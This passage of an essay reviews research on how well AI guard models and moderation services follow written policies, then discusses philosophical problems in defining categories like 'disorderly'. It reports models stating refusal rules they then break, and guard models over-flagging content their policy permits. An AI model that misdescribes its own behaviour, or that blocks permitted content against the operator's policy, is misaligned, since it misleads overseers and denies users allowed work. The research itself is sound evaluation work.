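A written policy is often a numbered list, so a tester can delete one rule. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, took content that broke a policy and deleted only the rules it broke. The policy now allowed the content, so the verdict should have changed to "safe".

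Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, followed a change in its rules in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned before answering. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model built to apply custom policies, did so in 36%. If a bank dropped its rule against recommending individual shares, a detector with DynaGuard-8B's record would keep flagging most of those recommendations.

The 64% may overstate how well Qwen3-4B did, because the model was poor at finding violations even when given the whole policy (its F1 was 27 out of 100). A model that tends to answer "safe" anyway will often be right once the rule is removed. Comparing the reasoning version with DynaGuard is fairer because their F1 scores were nearly equal, at 55 and 57, and the gap between those two is the widest.

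When Li and colleagues deleted every rule from the policy, all three models classified nearly everything as safe. DynaGuard's verdicts therefore seem to depend on whether the policy has rules, but only loosely on what those rules are. Shuffling the rules also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%, even though their order doesn't change what the policy forbids.

Li and colleagues conclude that specialized training has weakened the model's ability to reason about policies. That may be right, but DynaGuard was the only specialized model in the deletion test. The test also works only if the labels list every rule the content broke. If the labels left one out, "unsafe" was still the correct answer.

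The guard model LPG trains on a different list of rules for each example and must give the number of any rule it flags as broken. It averaged 84.5% accuracy on tests of custom policies. The rule numbers may be as useful to a customer as the accuracy, because a moderator can look up the rule and check whether it is relevant to the post.

### Images

A photograph of a naked body may be fine in a medical course and unacceptable in an app for families. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses cases like this in a test of 265 images, each judged under an average of seven or eight sets of policies. Almost every image should pass under at least one set and be blocked under another.

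The main measure pairs two policies that require opposite verdicts on the same image, and credits the model only if it gets both right. A model that always blocks nudity or always allows it scores zero on the nudity pairs. Guessing would get at most about a quarter of the pairs right.

| Model | Accuracy on single verdicts | Both verdicts right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 18.8% |
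| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 50.6% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1% | 72.1% |

The best of the three commercial models got only about half the pairs right, while people who tried the task were right 89% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 apparently often gave an image the same verdict whatever the policy. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, so these results may understate how well their current models do.

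Some of the models' errors could be faults in the labels. To produce the labels, three AI models recorded features of each image, such as whether it showed a weapon or a medical setting, and software then applied the policies to those features. In the experiment on meals and dogs, verdicts worked out from features were stricter than the ones people gave directly. The human result suggests that faulty labels affect a minority of cases at most.

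Song and colleagues trained PolicyShiftGuard-7B, a small model, on matched pairs in which the same image appears once with a policy that blocks it and once with a policy that allows it. Training penalizes the model unless its score for "unsafe" is clearly higher under the blocking policy. Without that penalty, its average F1 fell from 76.9 to 59.2, so the extra examples alone don't explain the improvement. DeCoS similarly applies competing definitions to the same evidence.

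PolicyShiftGuard's accuracy was 86.3% on policies like the ones it had trained on but 69.9% on new ones, where Gemini 3 Flash reached 78.3%. PolicyShiftGuard still got more of the pairs right on new policies (70.4% against 55.9%), so a customer writing an unusual policy would need to try both.

An earlier benchmark, in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026), applied five policies to one set of images. The most permissive allowed everything, and the strictest banned pictures of people kissing. Piao and colleagues report that models did well under conventional policies and badly under strange ones, which would suggest that they fall back on ordinary ideas of what is acceptable.

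Their figures fit a simpler explanation at least as well: the models seem to have given mostly the same answer whatever the policy, and scored well when the policy happened to suit that answer. GLM-4V, a general model, scored zero under the policy that allowed everything, so it must have called every image unsafe. Under the strictest policy it had an F1 of 73, but 59% of the images broke that policy, so a detector that flags everything would get about 74. Llama Guard scored 100% when everything was allowed and zero under three of the other four policies, as if it passed nearly every image.

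Piao and colleagues give the example of QwenGuard, a specialized image guardrail. The policy explicitly permitted historical and educational displays of guns, but QwenGuard flagged a revolver in what looked like a museum. When asked how many cars were coming in a picture of a street, it produced a safety report on the street.

One research team suggests rewarding a detector during training for verdicts that match whichever policy is in force. A version of the team's own detector trained this way got only 4% of the pairs right in a later test by Song and colleagues.

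### Moderation services with fixed categories

Many customers can't supply a definition, because commercial moderation services come with their own categories. Researchers can still send the same text to several services and see whether "hate speech" means the same thing in each.

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, did this with five services in 2024, using about five million queries. These are the results for Civil Comments, a set of reader comments of which half were hateful or toxic according to the labels:

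| Service | Harmless comments flagged | Harmful comments missed |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% |
| Perspective API | 3.3% | 20.9% |

A newspaper that used Google's service would have blocked more than half of its readers' harmless comments. With Perspective, the newspaper would have blocked very few harmless comments but let through a fifth of the harmful ones. Perspective did much worse on veiled insults, missing 75% of the hateful statements in ToxiGen, a partly machine-written dataset that mostly avoids slurs.

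Some of these differences come from thresholds, which customers can often change, and others come from the categories. Some services don't clearly define their categories, so Hartmann and colleagues had to choose the ones that seemed closest to each dataset and use the highest score. A service that "missed" a comment may have been using a narrower definition, but a customer can't check that if the company hasn't published its definition.

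Hartmann and colleagues also tested a change that shouldn't affect a sentence's score. They replaced the name of a minority group with that of a majority group and left the rest of the sentence alone. On a scale from 0 to 1, sentences with the word "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than the same sentences with the majority group's name. Google's service labeled 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people toxic, although only 200 were. It's hard to think of a published definition of hate speech that would justify these results, so the services were probably relying on words that appear often in hateful training examples.

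In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems, including language models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They built more than 1.3 million sentences from templates, which let them aim the same insult at any of 125 groups. For hateful sentences about Christians, Mistral's moderation service gave an average score of 0.97 and Perspective gave 0.59. For those about "woke people", Mistral's service averaged 0.94 and OpenAI's averaged 0.42.

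Comparing raw scores exaggerates the disagreement, because the systems use different scales. Judging by their verdicts, OpenAI's service flagged text scoring above about 0.40 and Mistral's flagged text scoring above about 0.63, so a score of 0.5 leads to an alert from OpenAI's service but not from Mistral's.

The services' scores also differ for friendly sentences, by more than different scales could explain. Mistral's service scored positive statements about Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, and OpenAI's scored them 0.03. For slurs against Black people, Claude scored sentences like "all [slur] are great people" between 0.86 and 1.00, while OpenAI's service scored them between 0.02 and 0.14. Either approach is defensible, because people can disagree about whether a slur is hateful in every sentence or only in hostile ones, and about whether praise for the Klan counts as an attack on the people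 it has terrorized. A platform that buys one of these services takes a position on both questions, probably without knowing it.

Fasching and Lelkes gave the language models no definition of hate speech, because they wanted to learn what each model would label as hate speech without one. Their results therefore don't show whether the models' labels would match if they all received the same written policy. The template sentences also lack the context and coded language of real posts.

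### Models and their own stated rules

If a company hasn't published its definition, a customer might ask the model for it. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) tested whether the answer would be reliable. Mittal asked four models when they would refuse a request in each of 45 harm categories, what exceptions they made, and whether framing such as fiction changed anything. In separate conversations, Mittal sent the models harmful prompts from the same categories and compared their responses with the stated rules.

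| Model | Categories it claimed always to refuse | Average share of responses that matched its rules |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 55% |
| o4-mini | 20 | 80% |

DeepSeek's stated policy was never to help with religious proselytizing, but it then wrote a cheerful Facebook post promoting Hinduism. Most mismatches were of this kind, where a model's stated policy was to refuse everything in a category, but it then helped. o4-mini gave no usable rule in 13 categories. When asked about its policy on hate speech, it replied, "I'm sorry, but I can't share that." The four models stated the same type of rule in only five of the 45 categories.

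The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Most of the prompts were reworded versions of a smaller set, some in other languages. The software recognized refusals mainly by looking for phrases such as "I cannot", so it may have counted a long refusal in Chinese as help. Microsoft's content filter also blocked some prompts before they reached o4-mini, and Mittal counted these as refusals by the model. DeepSeek classified all the stated rules, including its own, though GPT-4o agreed with 87% of its classifications.

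The questions asked for precise commitments and included a warning that the models would be tested, which may also have pushed the models toward firm rules they had never been trained to follow. A model given a list of harms that includes "religious proselytizing" may well infer that it should refuse. But a customer who asked a model for its policy would probably make the same mistake and get a document that describes the model badly.

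### When the text and the training disagree

If a detector fails these tests, whoever chose and labeled its training examples still controls much of what it flags, even though the operator typed the definition. The operator and people who read its policy may not know this. A city could publish a narrow definition, such as "a person holding a knife", while its cameras flag people running, fighting or lying on the ground. The published definition would then mislead the public more than an openly fixed list of events would.

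A detector can fail a test for reasons other than following its training over its written definition. If an operator adds "vaping" to the definition and gets no alerts, the picture may be too blurred to show a vape. If vaping alerts continue after the operator deletes the word, the evidence is stronger, because the detector must be responding to something other than the current definition. Deleting a term is therefore more informative than adding one, and it is also easy to try.

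A customer such as a transit agency could run this test without a research team. It could take a hundred clips from its own stations, write two definitions that differ in one respect, and have staff decide which clips should trigger an alert under each. It could then count the clips on which the detector matches the staff's decisions under both definitions, and repeat the test whenever the vendor updates the model. The clips should include several kinds of incident, because a detector that ignores the definition will pass if they show only one kind of incident and empty platforms.

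A good result shows that the detector follows definitions like the ones in the test, but those definitions may still be unfair. A detector that followed Piao and colleagues' strictest policy perfectly would block every picture of a couple kissing.

The test is also harder to run on the words that cause most of the arguments. Everyone knows which alerts should disappear when an operator replaces "shooting" with "explosion". Replacing "loitering" with "suspicious loitering" should presumably remove some alerts too, but the staff who label the clips may disagree about which ones. A detector could pass by matching the majority of one group of staff and fail with a different group.

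## Whether the category can be specified without taking a side

Staff who disagree about which clips show "suspicious loitering" can't settle the matter by running the detector again. A maker that doesn't want to take sides might look for a neutral definition, but "neutral" can mean at least three things:

- Value-free: the definition doesn't depend on any judgment about what is good or bad.
- Widely acceptable: people with different values can all live with the definition.
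- Evenly applied: after somebody has fixed the definition, the detector treats similar cases alike.

Software can evenly apply a rule that flags anyone who lies down in a station for more than five minutes, whether that person is a banker who missed the last train or a homeless man. But the rule isn't value-free, because somebody decided that lying down deserves an alert. It may not be widely acceptable either, because most of the burden falls on homeless people. A company that calls its detector neutral because the same timer runs for everyone has shown only that it applies the rule evenly. A rule can also be widely accepted but unevenly applied. Nearly everyone might accept a platform's written definition of hate speech while its software gives a higher score to an otherwise identical sentence that mentions gay people.

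### Whether "disorderly" splits into a description and a judgment

Philosophers call words like "disorderly", "cruel" and "courageous" thick because they seem to describe and evaluate at once. "Bad" and "wrong" are thin because they evaluate without describing much. Bernard Williams introduced the label "thick" in 1985, but R. M. Hare had drawn a similar distinction in 1952, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*.

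Hare thought the descriptive and evaluative parts of a word like "disorderly" can be separated. On the simplest version of this view, the word means roughly "shouting, fighting or blocking the way in a public place, and bad for that reason". An engineer could then build a value-free detector of those behaviors and leave it to others to call them bad.

John McDowell objected, as did Williams and Hilary Putnam, that an outsider who has the description but doesn't know why the community objects to disorder can't predict which new cases the community will call disorderly. If Hare is right, the outsider should be able to. An outsider looking for people who shout and block the pavement would pick out a wedding party as well as a group of drunks, while the locals might call only the drunks disorderly. An exception for weddings wouldn't help for long, because the next case might be a carnival or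 a picket line. The disorderly cases may have nothing in common except that they deserve a certain kind of disapproval.

Putnam used cruelty as his example. Surgeons caused terrible pain before anesthesia but weren't normally cruel, while someone who corrupts a gifted young person to ruin their talent may be very cruel without causing obvious pain. A description such as "causes deep suffering" therefore wrongly includes the surgeons and can miss the person who ruins the talent.

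Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From thick to thin*, accept that the outsider would fail, but deny that this makes the two parts inseparable. They suggest two ways in which a word can combine description with thin evaluation and still defeat the outsider. Their examples are words such as "selfish" and "courageous", but both ways also seem to fit "disorderly":

- The description may be incomplete. "Disorderly" could mean that an act is wrong because of some way in which it affects other people in a public place, without specifying which way. This excludes tax fraud, but it doesn't settle whether sleeping on a bench counts. To settle that, someone has to decide which effects make an act wrong.
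- The description may contain a value judgment of its own. "Disorderly" could mean getting in the way of something good that other people are doing in a public place, and being wrong for that reason. Someone then has to decide whether skateboarding is a good use of a square before they can tell whether the shoppers are disrupting the skateboarders or the other way around.

A defender of McDowell could reply that people judge what is disorderly without first judging what is good for the square. They may think skateboarding is bad for the square because it already strikes them as disorderly. Elstein and Hurka consider a similar reply about integrity and courage, and grant that a judgment in thick terms can be evidence for one in thin terms. But they think the thin judgment explains the thick one. On their view, skateboarding would be disorderly because it spoils something good.

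For someone building a detector, this dispute matters less than it first appears, because on both McDowell's view and Elstein and Hurka's, someone has to make value judgments to know which clips belong in the category. Elstein and Hurka concede that McDowell's argument works against the simple analysis, which would have given an engineer a value-free description of the same cases.

A trained classifier can predict people's labels without sharing their disapproval, but this doesn't refute McDowell's argument, because the classifier learns from thousands of verdicts that already reflect those people's values. A better test would be whether a classifier given only value-free features could keep matching people's verdicts on quite new kinds of cases.

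Some philosophers think that disapproval comes from how people use thick words, not from what the words mean. Even if they are right, the choice of label matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people who reject the sexual morality behind "chaste" are reluctant to say that someone is chaste, isn't chaste, or might be chaste. An alert for "possible disorderly conduct" may likewise convey disapproval to a guard, despite the word "possible", whereas "person lying on floor" conveys much less.

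### Contested words and borderline cases

Raters can disagree about a word without disagreeing about values. *Vagueness Inconsistency Interpretation* (2023) gives the example of an employee who tells a benefits officer that both children are over 21. The officer calls this too vague, because children sometimes qualify until they turn 26. The remark isn't specific enough, and giving the children's ages would fix it. Philosophers, however, usually call a word vague when it has borderline cases. It can be unclear whether someone is "bald" or "rich", and more facts about that person may not help.

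Many disputes about alerts could be over where to set a threshold. Two guards may agree that three minutes in a doorway is fine and an hour is loitering, yet disagree about twelve minutes. Any time limit near the middle of that range should satisfy them both. Disagreement among raters therefore does not always reflect a difference in values.

Other disputes would remain under any such limit. Gallie (1956) points out in *Essentially Contested Concepts* that people arguing about whether a picture is painted in oils normally agree on what that means, while people arguing about whether it is a work of art often don't. He called concepts such as art and democracy "essentially contested" and thought disputes about them could be endless but still reasonable.

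Gallie imagined a bowling championship without points or judges, in which the title belongs to whoever plays the game best. One team concentrates on speed, another on direction, and others on height or spin. Every team needs some of each, and its supporters can give good reasons for their ranking of these qualities, but no general rule can decide between the rankings. People who argue about democracy similarly disagree about how to rank the power to vote a government out, equal access to office and active participation.

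Gallie's account fits "public order" better than "disorderly," because he was writing about valued achievements. Public order plausibly includes quiet, cleanliness, safety and the freedom to gather, and a shopkeeper and a teenager may rank these differently. If one guard thinks an hour on a bench is plainly loitering and another thinks it plainly isn't, they probably disagree about what order is for, and a new time limit won't resolve that. Developers could look for such cases by showing raters the same clips twice, since people seem likely to change their answers on borderline clips but repeat them on contested ones.

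Gallie also required the parties to accept a common model, such as a founding team whose play they all admire, because otherwise they might be talking about different things. "Disorderly" probably doesn't meet this requirement. A resident who worries about litter and an officer who worries about fights may have no shared picture of an orderly street. If so, they need two detectors with different names rather than a single compromise definition.

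Bowker (2026), in *When I say essentially contested concept*, uses Gallie's idea to explain why professionalism in medicine has so many definitions, arguing that they reflect how the concept is built rather than anyone's failure. This supports Jacobs and Wallach's advice not to wait for everyone to agree on a definition.

Väyrynen (2014), in *Essential Contestability and Evaluation*, objects that such disputes don't have to involve evaluative words. People can disagree about whether a day of long, mild pain is more painful than a day with short bursts of severe pain, because they may weigh duration and intensity differently. Yet Väyrynen argues that "painful" isn't evaluative in its meaning, even if pain is always bad.

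"Crowded" seems to work the same way. One platform may be packed for a minute and another fairly full for an hour, and people can disagree about which is more crowded. So a long dispute about a category doesn't prove that its name is evaluative. But whoever decides how much density and duration count toward an alert has a purpose in mind, such as preventing a crush or keeping the trains on time, and people can disagree about that purpose too.

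### Five ways to choose the definition

In 1961, the philosopher Ernest Nagel suggested how scientists might keep values out of their claims. He distinguished appraising something, which means endorsing an ideal and judging whether the thing meets it, from estimating how far it has the features the ideal mentions. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova restates the proposal as a rule that scientists should make only conditional claims. For a detector, such a claim would be "If 'disorderly' means playing amplified music on a platform, this clip is disorderly," which even someone who enjoys music on platforms can accept.

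The conditional claim is value-free, but a guard who gets an alert for "disorderly conduct" doesn't see the condition. Somebody also has to choose the definition used in that condition, and Alexandrova objects that this choice reintroduces values. A maker has five main ways to choose the definition.

The category can be defined by a list of observable events, as it mostly was in the French decree, but choosing what goes on the list is a value judgment. A list that includes passengers lying on the floor but not guards shoving passengers protects some people but not others. Verdicts inferred from features can also be harsher than those people reach directly, as they were for school meals and dogs. The best defense of a list is that everyone can see it, and that people who disagree about disorder can often agree about a particular entry, such as a person on the tracks.

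That defense is weaker if the product keeps the old word. Waldron, in *Is the Rule of Law an Essentially Contested Concept (in Florida)?*, notes that well-defined technical terms hardly ever replace loose ones, partly because theorists usually propose dozens of them. The same has happened with "loitering". Manufacturers define it with different time limits, and the guard who reads the alert still understands the word in its ordinary sense.

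Using existing law leaves the definition to legislators, but the maker still chooses which country's law to follow and which offenses to include. A vague law, like the old vagrancy ordinances, gives an engineer little guidance, and a detector based on a repressive law adopts the values behind it, as with Hikvision's protest alarms. People also disagree about what respect for the law requires. Waldron describes how both sides in the dispute over Florida's votes in the 2000 presidential election appealed to the rule of law, as did the majority and the dissenters on the state's supreme court.

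The best defense of this strategy is that an elected parliament has a better claim than a camera company to decide what people may do in the street, because voters can replace its members. The strength of this defense depends on how the country makes its laws.

A company that averages its raters' answers can say it is reporting the community's opinion and not its own, but somebody still has to decide whom to recruit, whether their votes count equally, and how many votes are enough for an alert. Alexandrova rejects a similar plan for well-being, which is to use whatever definition the community uses, because people within a community disagree and any way of resolving their disagreement is itself a value choice.

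One defense of averaging raters' judgments is that the result is a fact, such as "four in ten of these raters called the clip disorderly," and a company that publishes it lets other people decide what to do about it. Equal votes are also a familiar way to settle arguments, though they are harder to accept for a minority that is outvoted whenever the question is about that minority.

A maker that tries to stay out of the argument by letting the customer define the category still decides which definitions to allow and which one to supply as the default. Some detectors also barely follow the definition the customer types. The customer also has a stake in the definition. For example, a shopping center's definition of "disorderly" may suit its shops much better than the teenagers who meet there.

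The best defense of letting customers choose the definition is that places differ and customers know their own. But being able to choose a definition doesn't make anyone examine the values behind it. Alexandrova observes that researchers have many measures of well-being and often choose one because it is easy to use or familiar in their discipline.

The maker can also settle the definition by a public procedure, such as a consultation or a citizens' panel. But someone still has to decide who takes part, which options they see and how much agreement is enough. Requiring broad agreement, as Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution did, leaves out the most divisive questions. The best defense of such a procedure is that the people who lose have had a hearing and know the reasons for the decision, which makes it easier to reopen.

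None of these strategies makes the category value-free. They can make it neutral in the other two senses, under different conditions:

| Strategy | Widely acceptable if | Evenly applied if |
|---|---|---|
| Observable events | People agree on the entries, whatever they think "disorder" is | The software detects each event equally well for everyone |
| Existing law | The people affected accept the lawmakers' authority | The detector covers everyone the law covers, and nobody else |
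| Average of raters | The same minority doesn't always lose | Similar items go to similar mixes of raters |
| Customer's definition | The people filmed or moderated accept the customer's authority | The detector follows the text |
| Public procedure | The people affected can take part and accept the procedure | Someone checks the detector against the agreed definition |

### Objectivity through disclosure and challenge

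Alexandrova thinks that researchers can be objective without being value-free. She calls "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being" a mixed claim. It reports a statistical relation, but one of its terms depends on a value judgment, in this case about what it means for a life to go well. "Disorderly conduct increases after 10 p.m." would be another mixed claim.

Such claims carry two main dangers. One is imposition, when experts use a conception of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject. The other is inattention, when experts don't notice they have made a value judgment. A UK Treasury economist once insisted to a civil servant that cost-benefit analysis "is what evaluation means". An engineer who says that loitering simply is staying in a zone for more than N seconds makes the same mistake.

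Alexandrova proposes three rules:

1. Disclose the value judgments in a measure, and acknowledge the alternatives.
2. Check whether the finding holds under the rival definitions. If it does, nobody has to settle the argument. Sometimes it doesn't. A 2010 study found that high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being, so whether economic growth promotes well-being may depend on the definition.
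3. If the definition makes a difference, choose it through a public discussion that includes the people affected.

Her example of the third rule is a consultation that the UK's Office for National Statistics ran from 2010 to 2012, asking the public whether its proposed measures of national well-being gave a complete picture. The office dealt with disagreement largely by including as many items as it could, from happiness to life expectancy. That approach would work poorly for detectors, because a station that flagged everything any passenger considered disorderly would flag almost everyone.

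*Can the science of well-being be value free?* argues that a measure doesn't have to capture the one true theory of well-being to be legitimate, but that legitimacy does require people to make value judgments openly, involve the relevant parties and pay attention to conflicts. *Positive Psychology Is Value-Laden* makes a related argument, that psychologists who study human flourishing would make their field more objective by embracing its values.

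One objection to value-laden definitions is that they can decide the findings in advance. The philosopher Heather Douglas warns that people's values aren't good evidence of how the world is. A researcher who counts only virtuous people as doing well will find that sociopaths are doing badly, and a police department that counts sleeping outdoors as disorder will find disorder wherever people are homeless. Alexandrova replies that every definition of well-being limits what researchers can find, and that once they have fixed the definition, their values should not affect whether they accept a result. This rule prevents a department from fudging its count, but it doesn't protect people from a bad definition.

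Nagel's supporters could instead propose that scientists handle facts and philosophers or elected officials handle values. Alexandrova answers that value choices arise throughout a study, and that researchers learn about values from facts. Psychologists who know what happens to orphans in institutions, for example, have good reason to think that attachment matters to a child's well-being. This reply seems right for station staff and moderators, who see what happens after an alert. It is weaker for a vendor, which profits from selling the software and may never learn what follows an alert.

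An open procedure can also lead to a bad definition, as it did when Chicago's council approved one for loitering after public testimony. Alexandrova claims only that the outcome deserves trust, at least from people who have had a hearing and whose views are "admissible in a democracy". So it matters whom the organizers invite, and someone has to decide which views are admissible. She concedes that such exercises are expensive and difficult, and that they may fail.

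According to *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being*, a review of Alexandrova's later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she holds that traditional theories of well-being can inspire a scientific measure but can't justify it. A lot then depends on the quality of the discussion.

These objections show that disclosing a definition and letting people challenge it doesn't guarantee that it is fair. But the objections don't justify secrecy, since people can hardly correct a bad definition they have never seen.

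### What this would require of a detector's maker

The manufacturer would first have to state what the category is, as well as how the software measures it. Alexandrova complains that researchers build indices of child well-being from figures such as infant mortality and school attendance but usually don't say what child well-being is. A manufacturer makes the same omission if it publishes a time limit for loitering without explaining why a long stay is a problem.

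A specification that takes no side would also have to show how much the alerts depend on the definition. Suppose a transit agency runs its detector on a week of footage using three definitions of "disorderly", written by the police, a passengers' group and a homeless charity. Together they produce 200 different alerts, 140 of which appear under all three. The agency can act on those 140 without settling the argument, although all three groups might have overlooked the same problem. The other 60 are the cases in dispute, and discussing them is more useful than debating the word again.

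Alexandrova lists four groups to consult: scholars of the subject, the people who measure it, those who will use the results, and a representative sample of those affected. At a station, these might be researchers who study public order, the developers and raters, the staff and police, and the passengers. A sample of passengers could easily miss people who sleep in the station or whom the police often stop, so the organizers would have to look for them.

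Good test scores don't replace any of this. *Is Well-being a Number?* criticizes psychologists for checking well-being questionnaires mostly against similar questionnaires or easily observed behavior, which makes a philosophical question look technical. Testing a new safety classifier on benchmarks written from policies similar to its own may have the same problem.

Because the value choices keep coming up, one consultation before launch wouldn't be enough. The maker would have to consult people again when it hires different raters, moves the threshold or retrains the model in a way that changes who gets flagged. People who object would need a reasoned answer, and someone would need the power to change the rule.

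Makers may reply that disclosure helps people evade the detector, since a thief who knows the limit is five minutes can leave after four. This is a fair reason to show some thresholds only to an independent reviewer, but it isn't a reason to hide what the detector is for.
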